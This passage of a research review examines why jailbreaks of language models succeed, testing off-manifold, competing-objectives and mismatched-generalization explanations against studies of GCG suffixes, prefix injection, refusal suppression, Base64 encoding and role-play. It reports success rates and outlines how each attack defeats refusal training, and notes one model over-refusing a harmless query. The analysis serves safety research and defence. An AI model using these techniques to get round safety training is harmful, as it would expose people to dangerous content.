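*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found low dimensions around individual tokens and took them to suggest a manifold. But its measurements are compatible with those above, because the dimension can be low everywhere and still vary too much from token to token for a single smooth manifold. In that case, there is no well-defined surface from which to measure a suffix's distance.

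Activations look more promising because they reflect the whole context. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that activations in three families of small models vary in about 15 to 22 dimensions, within spaces of 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found 5 to 38 dimensions in spaces of up to 4,096. As with images, activations seem to fill only a thin region of the space.

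In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tokens of 2,244 long passages to see how disorder affects activations. They treated the activations of all the tokens in a passage as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's dimension at each layer. Shuffling raised the dimension, and passages with higher perplexity also tended to have higher-dimensional clouds. But earlier work that pooled only the last token of many passages had found that shuffling lowered the dimension, so the effect of disorder depends on which points researchers include. A higher dimension also doesn't mean that the activations have moved far, because a cloud can spread in more directions while staying close to where it was.

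Two studies measured more directly where jailbreaks sit among a model's activations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, modelled one region of activations for harmless instructions and another for harmful ones, then tracked jailbreaks from 12 attacks, including GCG. The jailbreaks often overlapped with the harmless region at the end of the prompt, then drifted towards the harmful one as the model wrote its answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, followed each prompt through the model's layers. Jailbreaks started near harmful requests and moved in among harmless ones in later layers.

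Neither method is well suited to detecting a departure from the manifold, so these results don't establish that jailbreaks stay on it. Liu and colleagues first projected the activations onto a few dimensions, which can discard the directions in which a suffix is abnormal. They also pooled the attacks, so the average may not describe GCG. Zhang and colleagues relied on which prompts were nearest, but even a point far from all the others has a nearest neighbour. They do say that plain GCG produces anomalous activations, which would support the off-manifold account.

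A model from Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) may be a better instrument. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, they trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations that Llama models produced while processing web text. It learned to generate activations nearly indistinguishable from real ones. They suggest that a high error from this model might flag unusual activations, but they did not test this. Measuring its error on activations from GCG suffixes and fluent jailbreaks would test the first premise fairly directly.

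Such a test should measure distance from the activations that natural text produces, not from those that any text can produce, because a suffix is itself text and its activations always fall in the larger set. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses the larger set. It proves that adding a steering vector almost surely creates activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. The proof relies on there being only countably many prompts, including all possible gibberish. By this standard, steering takes a model off the manifold, but a GCG suffix never does.

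### Is the model's behaviour there unconstrained?

Taken literally, the second premise predicts too much. If training had left the model's behaviour on gibberish entirely open, gibberish should usually produce nonsense. Steering that is too strong seems to have this effect. Luo and colleagues show a steered Llama model repeatedly writing "the determination of the method", and its writing became more fluent when they used their diffusion model to move the activations back towards the manifold. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise assumes that a model's output becomes less reliable the further its activations are from the manifold.

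A successful GCG attack gets a coherent answer to the harmful request, so the model must still process the request correctly, retrieve the relevant facts and write good sentences, even though it fails to refuse. Some suffixes may impair more than refusal, since the GCG attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored much lower when the judge also considered the quality of the answer. Still, the successful attacks are hard to explain if the model is far outside the region where it works properly. The comparison with steering is imperfect, because steering often changes the activations at every token, while a suffix acts only through its own tokens and the later tokens that attend to them.

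A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, much of it messy, whereas safety training may use only thousands of examples. The model's ability to answer could therefore extend to prompts with strange suffixes even if its tendency to refuse does not. But in that case the relevant region is the one safety training covers, which is much smaller than the manifold of natural text. The account then resembles mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues use to explain why Base64 requests work.

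Strange text does not always make refusal fail. In an example from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), adding a row of exclamation marks to a harmful request did not jailbreak the model, but adding a GCG suffix did. In the same paper, GCG suffixes influenced the model's processing over 1.5 times as strongly as other suffixes, including random characters. Random characters are improbable too, so improbability cannot be the whole reason that GCG suffixes work.

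### Does the search succeed because it leaves the manifold?

The third premise is true, since GCG does find suffixes that work. But this does not show that they work because they are gibberish, since a search that ignores readability would produce gibberish anyway. The same problem applies to the perpendicular steps in image space, because nearly all directions there lead off the manifold.

Kindermans and Staats dealt with this problem by confining the attack to the manifold, where it mostly failed. The closest equivalent for text is to search only fluent prompts, and such searches often succeed, as AutoDAN and PAIR show. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to leave the manifold of natural text. GCG suffixes could still work by leaving it, because readable attacks may succeed for a different reason.

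### What the account implies about a role-play

A role-play prompt is clearly on-manifold, at least by text probability. The web is full of stories, and a scene in which a retired road worker teaches an apprentice to cut down a stop sign is ordinary fiction. The off-manifold account therefore does not explain why a model would refuse a question asked directly but answer it inside a story.

It does suggest how to classify the failure. Stutz and colleagues argue that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalization errors, or ordinary mistakes on valid inputs. In their experiments, training on such examples made classifiers more accurate on normal images. By analogy, a model that answers the road worker's apprentice has made an ordinary mistake about which requests to refuse, and more varied safety training should help. The analogy doesn't explain why models make this mistake so often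 in stories.

A defender of the account could reply that the role-play is on the manifold of natural text but off the manifold of safety-training examples. This may well be true, but the reply risks making the account impossible to refute, because any harmful request that a model answers could then count as unlike its safety training. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how far a prompt is from the safety-training examples before they know whether the model refuses it.

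## Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The off-manifold account does little to explain why role-play jailbreaks work, but Wei and colleagues offer an explanation based on how developers train the model. They argue that safety training fails in two ways. Some prompts create competing objectives by making refusal conflict with following instructions or continuing text naturally. Others exploit mismatched generalization by using a kind of input that the model can interpret but its safety training never covered. Zhang and colleagues still sorted jailbreaks into these two groups in 2026.

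Wei and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2023, before GCG existed. They tried up to 30 prompt formats, including the plain request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The main test used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's attempts to attack its own models. They read every reply and labelled it as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear, but did not score accuracy. The models are long obsolete, so the success rates don't apply to current models, but they are still relevant to whether the explanation is right.

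### How objectives compete

Developers cannot train a chat model only to refuse, because it would forget how to do everything else. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training they describe as the basis for GPT-4's. In simplified form, that training maximises

$$J = R - \beta D + \gamma L.$$

$R$ is the reward for answers that people prefer, $D$ is how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model, and $L$ is how well the model still predicts pretraining text. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between these terms. Safety is part of the objective only through $R$, which also rewards helpfulness, so the model learns to weigh refusal against other goals. An attacker can look for prompts where those goals outweigh refusal when the model should refuse.

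Prefix injection is the simplest example. The attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement and then asks the stop-sign question. Asking for a particular opening is harmless, and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. It then has to continue. Cheerful agreement followed by a refusal is rare in pretraining text, so the likeliest continuation is an answer. In symbols,

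$$p(\text{opening, then answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = p(\text{opening} \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, opening}).$$

Instruction following raises the probability of the opening, and pretraining raises the probability of an answer once the opening is in place.

To test this, Wei and colleagues changed the required opening to "Hello!". The opening was still fixed, but a greeting can lead into a refusal as easily as into an answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 2 of the 32 requests, down from 7, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1, down from 9. With no attack, each model answered one request. Claude refused everything in both versions. The difference of five requests on GPT-4 could be partly luck, but the drop on GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to attribute to chance.

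Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. The prompt sets rules for the answer's wording, such as no apologies, no disclaimers and none of the words that refusals tend to contain. Models normally follow such rules, which makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely. The model is then more likely to start answering, and once it has started, pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Rules like these could easily exclude the stock openings that Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2's refusals.

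Refusal suppression worked on 8 requests to GPT-4, 5 to Claude and 9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Wei and colleagues inverted the rules, telling the model to consider apologising, the attack worked on none. This control is less clean than "Hello!" because the inverted rules encourage a refusal instead of leaving the matter open. A better comparison is their attack that banned punctuation, long words and the word "the" without mentioning refusal. It worked on 7 requests to GPT-4, 8 to Claude and 22 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their explanation, that a model cannot write its usual professional refusal in short words, is plausible, but it also suggests that the specific ban on apologies matters less than the inverted rules make it seem.

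### Capabilities that safety training missed

Base64 is the main example of mismatched generalization. Large models probably learn the encoding during pretraining, since it appears on the web and a model that can decode it predicts encoded text better. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions, and this carries over to encoded ones. Safety training probably includes no text this unnatural, so the model never learns to refuse requests written in Base64. As a result, it can read the encoded stop-sign question and answers it instead of refusing.

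Encoding a request in Base64 and asking for an encoded answer worked for 11 of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and 12 of the 32 to Claude. It worked for only one to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 29 of that model's replies were unclear. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64, so the attack had no capability to exploit. One model similarly misread a request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Asked for websites selling unlicensed guns, it recommended websites for fonts.

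In the ablations, an encoded request with no instruction about the answer worked on 3 requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude. A plain request with an encoded answer worked on 2 requests to GPT-4 and 1 to Claude. The attack worked far better with both encodings than with either alone, but these counts are too small to support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that encoding the request matters more.

One of the sample replies suggests why. GPT-4 decoded a request about money laundering, wrote it out in English, and then refused. Its safety training covered the request once it was in English. Answering in code keeps the model from writing the request out in English first. Wei and colleagues note that this resembles prefix injection, since in both attacks what the model has already written affects whether it refuses. So even their clearest case of mismatched generalization seems to involve competing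 objectives to some extent.

The table shows the share of the 32 requests that received a harmful answer. AIM is a role-play prompt that was popular online at the time.

| Attack | Failure mode | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% | 28% |
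| Base64 request and answer | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| AIM | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 | Both | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same three with rules on style and format | Both | 94% | 81% | 3% |

For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. The combined attacks worked well on the two stronger models but failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, again because it could not read them.

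### Role-play and persuasion

The competing-objectives explanation fits role-play prompts well. "Do Anything Now", a widely shared prompt of the period, gives the model dense instructions for playing a character, which engages instruction following. It also asks the model to start its reply with the character's name in brackets, which works like an injected prefix. AIM does much the same. In the stop-sign scene, the user has asked for a story, and the natural next line is the retired road worker telling the apprentice which saw to use, so a refusal would go against the instruction and interrupt the story.

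Claude's results show that developers can shift this balance. Three of the four role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site never worked on Claude, and the fourth worked on 3 requests. Wei and colleagues think Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play. If so, the training went too far, since under two of these prompts Claude also failed to answer a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". The training also didn't stop Base64 attacks.

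Wei and colleagues did not test persuasion, but later work extends their account to it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) classifies both persuasion and role-play under competing objectives. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) similarly explains story-based attacks as shifting the model's main objective from safety to completing the task.

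That explanation is inferred from which prompts succeeded, and no one observed an objective shifting. Persuasion could also work without any conflict between objectives, and success rates cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose the user claims to work for the council and to be clearing damaged signs. The model might still classify the request as harmful but answer because helpfulness outweighs safety, which would be competing objectives. Or it might treat the claim as true and classify the request as harmless, so the two would not conflict.

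### Does GCG automate prefix injection?

The argument for classing gibberish suffixes under competing objectives is that GCG is prefix injection with a search in place of a written request. Prefix injection asks the model to begin its response agreeably, and GCG searches for a suffix that makes such an opening probable. Zou and colleagues took the idea of targeting the opening partly from Wei and colleagues, and they describe the manual version, such as asking a model to respond with "sure", as only marginally successful. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) defines competing-objectives attacks as searches for a prompt that makes a harmful output most probable. That definition fits GCG but, read strictly, excludes a role-play prompt written without a search.

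The argument covers only part of how prefix injection works. Both attacks depend on the model continuing to answer after it opens with an agreement such as "Sure". But prefix injection produces that opening with an instruction the model has learned to follow, and a gibberish suffix contains no obvious instruction. Unless the suffix contains a hidden one, competing objectives can't explain why it makes the model say "Sure", though they can explain why the model continues afterward.

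Qi and colleagues tested how much an attack's success depends on the opening of the model's response. Their method for deepening refusal trains a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer, which should make it less likely to finish that answer. They applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

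| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer written into the reply | 42% to 57% | 3% to 5% |
| GCG, on the same benchmark of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on the requests from Zou and colleagues | 65.6% | 19.0% |

If GCG worked only by forcing a bad opening, its success should also have fallen to roughly 3% to 5%. It fell by half or more, so the opening probably matters a good deal, but something else seems to contribute. However, the retraining used the beginnings of actual harmful answers, so the model may have had less practice refusing after a polite "Sure, here is".

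*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) gives two interpretations of GCG's target. The suffix may cause the model to open with the target phrase, and that opening may cause it to comply. Alternatively, the phrase's probability may only be a good indicator of how willing the model is to comply, and the search may happen to find tactics that people also use as it raises that probability. The paper supports the second interpretation with the observation that suffixes sometimes succeed when the model never writes the target phrase. One universal suffix led a Llama model to offer its instructions in Chinese first, as if the prompt had asked for a foreign language.

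Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also saw models write the target opening and then refuse, Gemma most often. With a variant of GCG that places the optimised string at the start of the model's reply, they reached about the same loss on Gemma as on Llama, so the target opening was about equally probable for both models. But the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Gemma and 71% to Llama. The probability that a model starts by agreeing therefore doesn't determine whether it goes on to answer. They cannot rule out either reading and suspect that each is sometimes right, which seems fair.

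### Is gibberish one more input that safety training missed?

The rival argument is that gibberish suffixes belong in the same category as Base64 prompts. *AmpleGCG* (2024) describes GCG as targeting rare gibberish that developers cannot easily cover by adding more alignment data. If a model fails to refuse because its safety training never included such prompts, the failure is one of mismatched generalization.

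Mismatched generalization is hard to apply to GCG suffixes because it requires a capability that safety training didn't cover. For Base64, that capability is decoding. The request in a GCG prompt is in plain English, which safety training does cover, and the suffix contains nothing the model has to decode. The closest candidate is the ability to answer a question despite surrounding junk, which a model could well learn from messy web pages. But then any junk should work, and the row of exclamation marks in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* did not. A gap in safety training may explain why some gibberish succeeds, but it takes a search to find which gibberish does, and the gap doesn't explain the search's results.

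Peláez-González and colleagues avoid the problem by putting GCG in a third category, adversarial robustness. They define this as a weakness in parts of the space of harmful requests where safety training had too few examples to be reliable, a definition that is hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization. They also put TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) in this category, though it uses one language model to rewrite prompts in ordinary language until another complies. The category seems to be based more on how attackers find a prompt than on which weakness the prompt exploits.

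### Capabilities or errors

Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from classic adversarial examples. They write that jailbreaks aim to elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause errors, that they tend to be readable, and that one format can serve many requests. GCG suffixes are not readable, though a single suffix can work on many requests. Researchers can partly measure whether these suffixes elicit unsafe capabilities or cause errors.

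Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. They compared the accuracy of the jailbroken answers with that of the original model:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only answer quality. PAIR and TAP, which both produce fluent prompts, caused some of the largest losses, up to 92% in mathematics. Quality fell very little when the question followed many example dialogues in which an assistant complies. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already proposed that jailbreaks generally harm capabilities.

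The best recent figures for GCG come from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which tested Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. GCG suffixes barely reduced any model's accuracy. Complex ciphers greatly reduced the weaker models' accuracy, apparently because those models could not decode them, as mismatched generalization would predict. The GCG result is less informative than it looks, because the models would answer these questions without an attack, and a suffix that had no effect would also leave accuracy unchanged.

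Still, nothing here suggests that gibberish makes models err while fluent text draws on their abilities. If anything, some fluent attacks degrade the answer more. The distinction also can't settle whether the two kinds of jailbreak exploit the same weakness, because a single jailbreak can do both. When a GCG prompt succeeds, the model misclassifies a request it should refuse, much as an image network mislabels a cat, but it also shows an unsafe capability by answering the question correctly. The same is true of a model that explains how to cut down the sign in a story. The remark by Wei and colleagues describes what attackers want, which is much the same for both kinds of jailbreak.

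### Do the categories explain too much?

The main objection to the account is that it can fit almost any attack after the fact. Nearly every jailbreak asks for something a model would normally do, so it is easy to name an objective that competes with refusal. And whenever a jailbreak works, one can say that safety training did not cover that prompt.

The literature partly supports this complaint. Wei and colleagues themselves list requests for JSON, a structured data format, as an example of mismatched generalization, but they also use one as a "style injection" attack, which they explain by competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues put writing "Sure! Here is how" into a model's reply under mismatched generalization, although the model's reluctance to refuse after agreeing is half of the competing-objectives explanation of prefix injection. Researchers have placed GCG both under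 competing objectives and in a category of its own, and the reasoning in *AmpleGCG* would place it under mismatched generalization.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) instead sorts the same attacks by linguistic technique and allows one prompt to have several labels. It puts refusal suppression and AIM in different groups. This classification is tidier, but it describes how a prompt uses language and doesn't explain why the model complies.

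Wei and colleagues used competing objectives and mismatched generalization to design attacks before they knew whether the attacks would work. Their strongest combination beat every public jailbreak they tried on GPT-4 and Claude. They then tested it on 317 new requests written by GPT-4 that neither model would answer directly, and they did not look at these requests until they had finished collecting data. The combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, while the public jailbreak AIM succeeded on 86% and 0%. An explanation that only fitted old cases would probably not have led to attacks that worked this well.

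This shows that the ideas are useful for generating attacks, but not that they are right. A principle that suggests many attacks will probably suggest some that work, and the account did not predict that prefix injection would fail completely on Claude. Versions of several of the attacks were already circulating. The strongest combination uses both failure modes at once, so its success doesn't show how much each contributes. The "Hello!" control and GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Base64 are better evidence, even though the numbers are smaller, because those results could have contradicted the explanation.

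Later tests have done little to separate the categories. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used them as experimental conditions, fine-tuning commercial models on 100 harmful examples hidden among harmless ones, with a jailbreak added to each harmful request. Competing-objectives prompts, such as a reminder to be helpful and not refuse, produced the most harmful models in nearly every case, ahead of ciphers and rare languages. The categories therefore differ in practice. But the judge also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and a model may score lower on that simply because it is writing in a cipher. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the result is only weak evidence about why a prompt works on an unaltered model.

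Shida, Imai and Kansa tested combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026). The attacks combined a table contrasting good and bad responses, supposedly for educational purposes, with an expert persona and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The success rate was 14.3% with the table alone and 71.4% with all three elements. Shida and colleagues interpret this as support for mismatched generalization because, they argue, safety training had covered each element but not the combinations.

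The evidence for that is thin. Shida and colleagues tested 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the rates they report are the share of categories in which an attack succeeded, so 14.3% is one category and 71.4% is five. The table and the confidence rating together succeeded in five categories without the persona. The paper gives no results for the persona or the rating alone, and it does not examine what the model's safety training contained. Its definition of competing objectives includes requests framed as "for educational purposes", and the table uses that framing. As a third explanation, Shida and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks overload the model and leave less reasoning for safety. They could have separated these explanations by replacing the educational table with an equally demanding but irrelevant task. If the attack still worked, overload or an unfamiliar combination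 would be the better explanation, and if it failed, competing objectives would be.

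## What "the same weakness" means, and which predictions separate the accounts

A GCG suffix could be off-manifold input, a gap in safety training or an automated form of prefix injection, and nothing so far rules out any of these. It is also unclear what sharing a weakness with a persuasive prompt would mean. The two attacks could have the same cause in training, work through the same mechanism inside the model, or be fixed by the same remedy, and any one of these can be true without the other two.

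### Cause, route and remedy

Suppose a developer safety-trains a model only on plain English questions, and the model then answers the stop-sign question in Zulu or in Base64. The narrow training data causes both failures, but they could still happen in different ways. The model might represent the Zulu request as harmful without this triggering a refusal, but not represent the Base64 request as harmful until it starts decoding it. The remedies could differ too, since training the model to refuse in Zulu would probably not help with Base64.

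A shared route makes a shared remedy more likely but does not guarantee one. Suppose a gibberish suffix and a long role-play both keep the assistant-start tokens from taking in much information about the request. The role-play does this because training taught the model to attend to instructions about characters, and the suffix does it through an accident of the weights. If the developer trains the model to refuse harmful role-plays, it may learn only to refuse role-play, as Claude v1.3 apparently did, and the suffix will still work. A remedy aimed at the shared route, such as a limit on how much attention any stretch of text can draw, might stop both.

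The same remedy can easily work on both attacks even if they share neither a cause nor a route. For example, a filter that scans finished answers and blocks advice on cutting down road signs will stop any attack that produces such advice. A remedy is evidence of a common weakness only if it targets one attack and also works on the other.

Qi and colleagues argue that several attacks, including GCG, succeed for the same reason, which is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Another of these attacks leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings for picking tokens until the answer happens to open with something other than a refusal. Even if the two attacks share this cause, only GCG changes the model's activations on the prompt. In the other attack, those activations are the same as when the model refuses the request.

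Equally harmful behaviour also does not show that two attacks exploit the same weakness. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made two models harmful by changing their weights in three different ways, and concluded that "matched harmfulness does not imply a common failure mode". They did not study prompts, but the same caution applies.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, use "universality hypothesis" to mean that the same internal features underlie all types of jailbreak. The hypothesis matters in practice because simple defences could work broadly if it is true, whereas defences have to be more adaptive if it is false. They test it by training probes to predict whether some types of attack succeed, then applying those probes to a type left out of the training.

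### Sorting inputs by what training covered

The competing accounts are easier to compare if we ask, for a given input, whether pretraining covered similar inputs and whether safety training did.

| | Safety training covers it | Safety training does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining covers it | A plain request or a familiar role-play, which can fail through competing objectives | A Base64 request to a model that reads Base64, which fails through mismatched generalization |
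| Pretraining does not cover it | A known suffix that the developer has added to safety training | A new gibberish suffix, if it is truly off-manifold |

Pretraining "covers" a kind of input only if the model learned to handle it, so appearing in the data is not enough. ROT13 is on the web, but Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in it. A good check is whether the model can answer a harmless request in the same form. If it cannot, pretraining has not covered that form.

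Of the three explanations, only competing objectives applies to familiar input. Mismatched generalization and the off-manifold account both concern unfamiliar input, but they differ on whether the model understands it. Under mismatched generalization, the model does understand the input, as when it falls for a request written in Base64. Under the off-manifold account, the model doesn't understand a gibberish suffix, its reaction is an accident of the weights, and the search finds a suffix that happens to produce a reaction the attacker wants.

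GCG has no clear place in the table, because the plain request and the suffix can fall in different cells. Coverage is also a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues describe mismatched generalization as exploiting inputs that safety training covers "poorly", which is more realistic than no coverage at all.

Peláez-González and colleagues draw a different map, with competing objectives where the helpful and harmful parts of the safety-training data overlap, and mismatched generalization in the pretraining text outside that data. They put GCG in a separate category within the harmful part. They therefore treat a GCG prompt as a familiar kind of request with too few training examples, whereas the off-manifold account places it outside both the pretraining and safety-training data. They also describe the model's behaviour under mismatched generalization as unpredictable. That description fits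 off-manifold input better than Base64, which a capable model handles predictably.

### Two imaginary models

We can imagine two models. Model A refuses every harmful request in natural text, however the user frames it, but could respond in any way to other text. Model B ignores unnatural text completely, but has ordinary safety training with the usual faults.

| Attack | Model A: perfect on natural text | Model B: ignores unnatural text |
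|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | Can survive | Fails, because only the plain request is left |
| Role-play, persuasion or PAIR | Fails | Survives |
| AutoDAN's readable suffix | Fails | Survives |
| Base64, if it counts as natural | Fails | Survives |
| Base64, if it does not | Can survive | Fails, because nothing is left to answer |
| Random respelling | Can survive if the scrambling is heavy | Can survive if the scrambling is light |

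GCG may still work in Model A, but it isn't guaranteed to, because unconstrained behaviour need not be harmful. Most gibberish suffixes might only make the model output nonsense. But there are so many possible suffixes that GCG could succeed even if only a tiny fraction of them produce a harmful answer.

Base64 belongs with role-play if "natural" means text of a kind that pretraining covered, but with GCG if it means text that people can read. A study that sorts attacks by how they look to people could therefore misclassify attacks, such as Base64, that exploit mismatched generalization.

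The two models show that a weakness to gibberish and a weakness to fluent text can exist separately. They don't show which one GCG exploits in a real model, which probably has both. Image research has faced a similar problem. Adversarial images might exploit quirks of one classifier ("bugs") or patterns that are useful for classification ("features"), and *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a single classifier has both.

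Nakkiran first attacked a CIFAR-10 network in the standard way. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, and the images also fooled newly trained networks 52.1% of the time. He then changed the search to penalise images that also fooled an ensemble of ten other networks. The new images fooled the original network almost as often (98.6%), but fooled newly trained ones only 0.8% of the time. Whether an attacker finds a bug or a feature therefore depends on the search. By analogy, some GCG suffixes might carry a hidden instruction while others exploit an accidental flaw, even in the same model and with the same harmful request.

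### What each account predicts

The table below applies each explanation to gibberish suffixes. The last two rows also bear on how they compare with fluent jailbreaks.

| Question | Off-manifold | Mismatched generalization | Competing objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the gibberish be decoded? | No, it has no message | Yes, but the message fails in plain English | Yes, and the message works in plain English |
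| Does success survive a demand for readability? | It falls sharply | Only in readable forms that safety training missed | It mostly survives |
| Do small edits break the suffix? | Usually | Only if the model can no longer read it | Only if they change its meaning |
| What happens inside the model? | Abnormal activations, with no fixed point of failure | Normal understanding that does not trigger refusal | Another objective outweighs refusal |
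| Do corrections carry over between gibberish and fluent attacks? | No | Only between similar forms | Yes, if they strengthen refusal against its rivals |
| What does scale do by itself? | Little | Makes new forms work | Little |

**Decoding.** If a suffix has a hidden message, researchers can write that message in plain English and try it again. A suffix that exploits an accident has no message to translate. A hidden instruction to begin agreeably should still work in plain English, at least in part, because its effect comes from its meaning, but a message that worked only because of its strange form should fail, as the stop-sign question does when it is decoded from Base64.

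**Readability.** Stutz and colleagues suggest that leaving the manifold should be the "easiest" way to fool a well-trained classifier, and they found adversarial images much harder to obtain on the manifold. The off-manifold account therefore predicts that a search confined to readable text will succeed less often for the same effort. This prediction can hold even though some readable attacks exist. A fair test would vary only whether the text must be readable, and keep the model, the requests, the position of the suffix and the number of attempts the same.

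**Small edits.** Pratap and colleagues argue that a semantic jailbreak works through the prompt's meaning, so a typo or a synonym should rarely matter. If a gibberish suffix instead works through an accident of the weights, it has no meaning for an edit to preserve, and there is no reason to expect similar strings to work. Encodings are in between. Changing one character of a Base64 request garbles at most two letters, but deleting one can garble everything after it. Fragility is weaker evidence of an accident than it seems, because a search that stops at its first success may produce a suffix that barely works, even if that suffix is meaningful. Making the same edits to readable suffixes from a similar search would provide the missing comparison.

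**The internal route.** A prediction about the route has to specify where in the model an attack acts and which step of the computation it affects. For example, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines the flow of information from the suffix to the assistant-start tokens. The off-manifold account is vague about the route, since a suffix could accidentally disrupt any step, and different suffixes might disrupt different ones.

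The other two explanations, mismatched generalization and competing objectives, are hard to tell apart. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) points out that either could explain why a model recognises harm but does not refuse. Recognition may have failed to trigger refusal, which would be mismatched generalization, or instruction following may have overridden refusal, which would be competing objectives. Researchers could separate the two by weakening the model's tendency to follow the competing instruction. If refusal returns, competing objectives is the better explanation. If refusal was never triggered, it should not return.

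The accounts also differ on how far training against one attack should protect a model from others. Stutz and colleagues found that more ordinary training images improved a classifier's accuracy without changing its robustness to off-manifold attacks. If text behaves the same way, training on many role-plays should reduce role-play jailbreaks and leave GCG about as effective as before. Mismatched generalization predicts that a correction protects against other attacks only as far as the model generalises from it, which might be from one cipher to another but not to persuasion. Competing objectives allows the widest carry-over, because a model that learns to put refusal ahead of other instructions should resist both a role-play and a suffix with a hidden instruction. Training a model only to recognise role-play would not test this prediction, because it doesn't change the balance between objectives.

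**Scale.** Wei and colleagues argue that size alone will not fix competing objectives, because the problem is in what developers train the model to do. They argue that greater size can make mismatched generalization worse by giving the model abilities that safety training does not cover. They expected that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13 instructions. The off-manifold account gives little reason to expect size to matter, because even an enormous training set covers almost none of the possible gibberish. Of the three accounts, only mismatched generalization predicts that an attack can fail on a small model and start working on a larger one, so scale mainly helps to identify that weakness. Comparing commercial models is a poor test of this prediction, because newer models usually differ in their safety training as well as their size.

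### Why suppressed refusal does not discriminate

The table omits suppressed refusal, although it is probably the most natural thing to look for inside a jailbroken model. A jailbreak counts as successful only if the model complies, so every successful prompt must eventually lead the model to comply rather than refuse, whatever the prompt did earlier. Finding that a gibberish suffix and a persuasive prompt both reduce activation along the refusal direction therefore would not by itself show that they share a mechanism.

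The point is easy to state with probabilities. Let $E$ be the observation that refusal is low in successful jailbreaks, and let $A$ and $B$ be two explanations. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both explanations make $E$ nearly certain, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, so observing $E$ barely changes how likely one explanation is relative to the other.

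The token at which researchers measure also matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguish the refusal direction from a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. They measure harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. At the last token of the prompt, the model's representations of harmful requests it accepts cluster with those of harmless requests it accepts. A low refusal reading there mostly indicates that the model will comply, and it does not show whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and complied anyway.

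The argument applies to the model's behaviour, not to every measurement of the refusal direction. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this direction stayed active while the model read successful PAIR prompts. This exception is more informative than the usual pattern, because either something later overrode the signal or the direction does not fully capture refusal.

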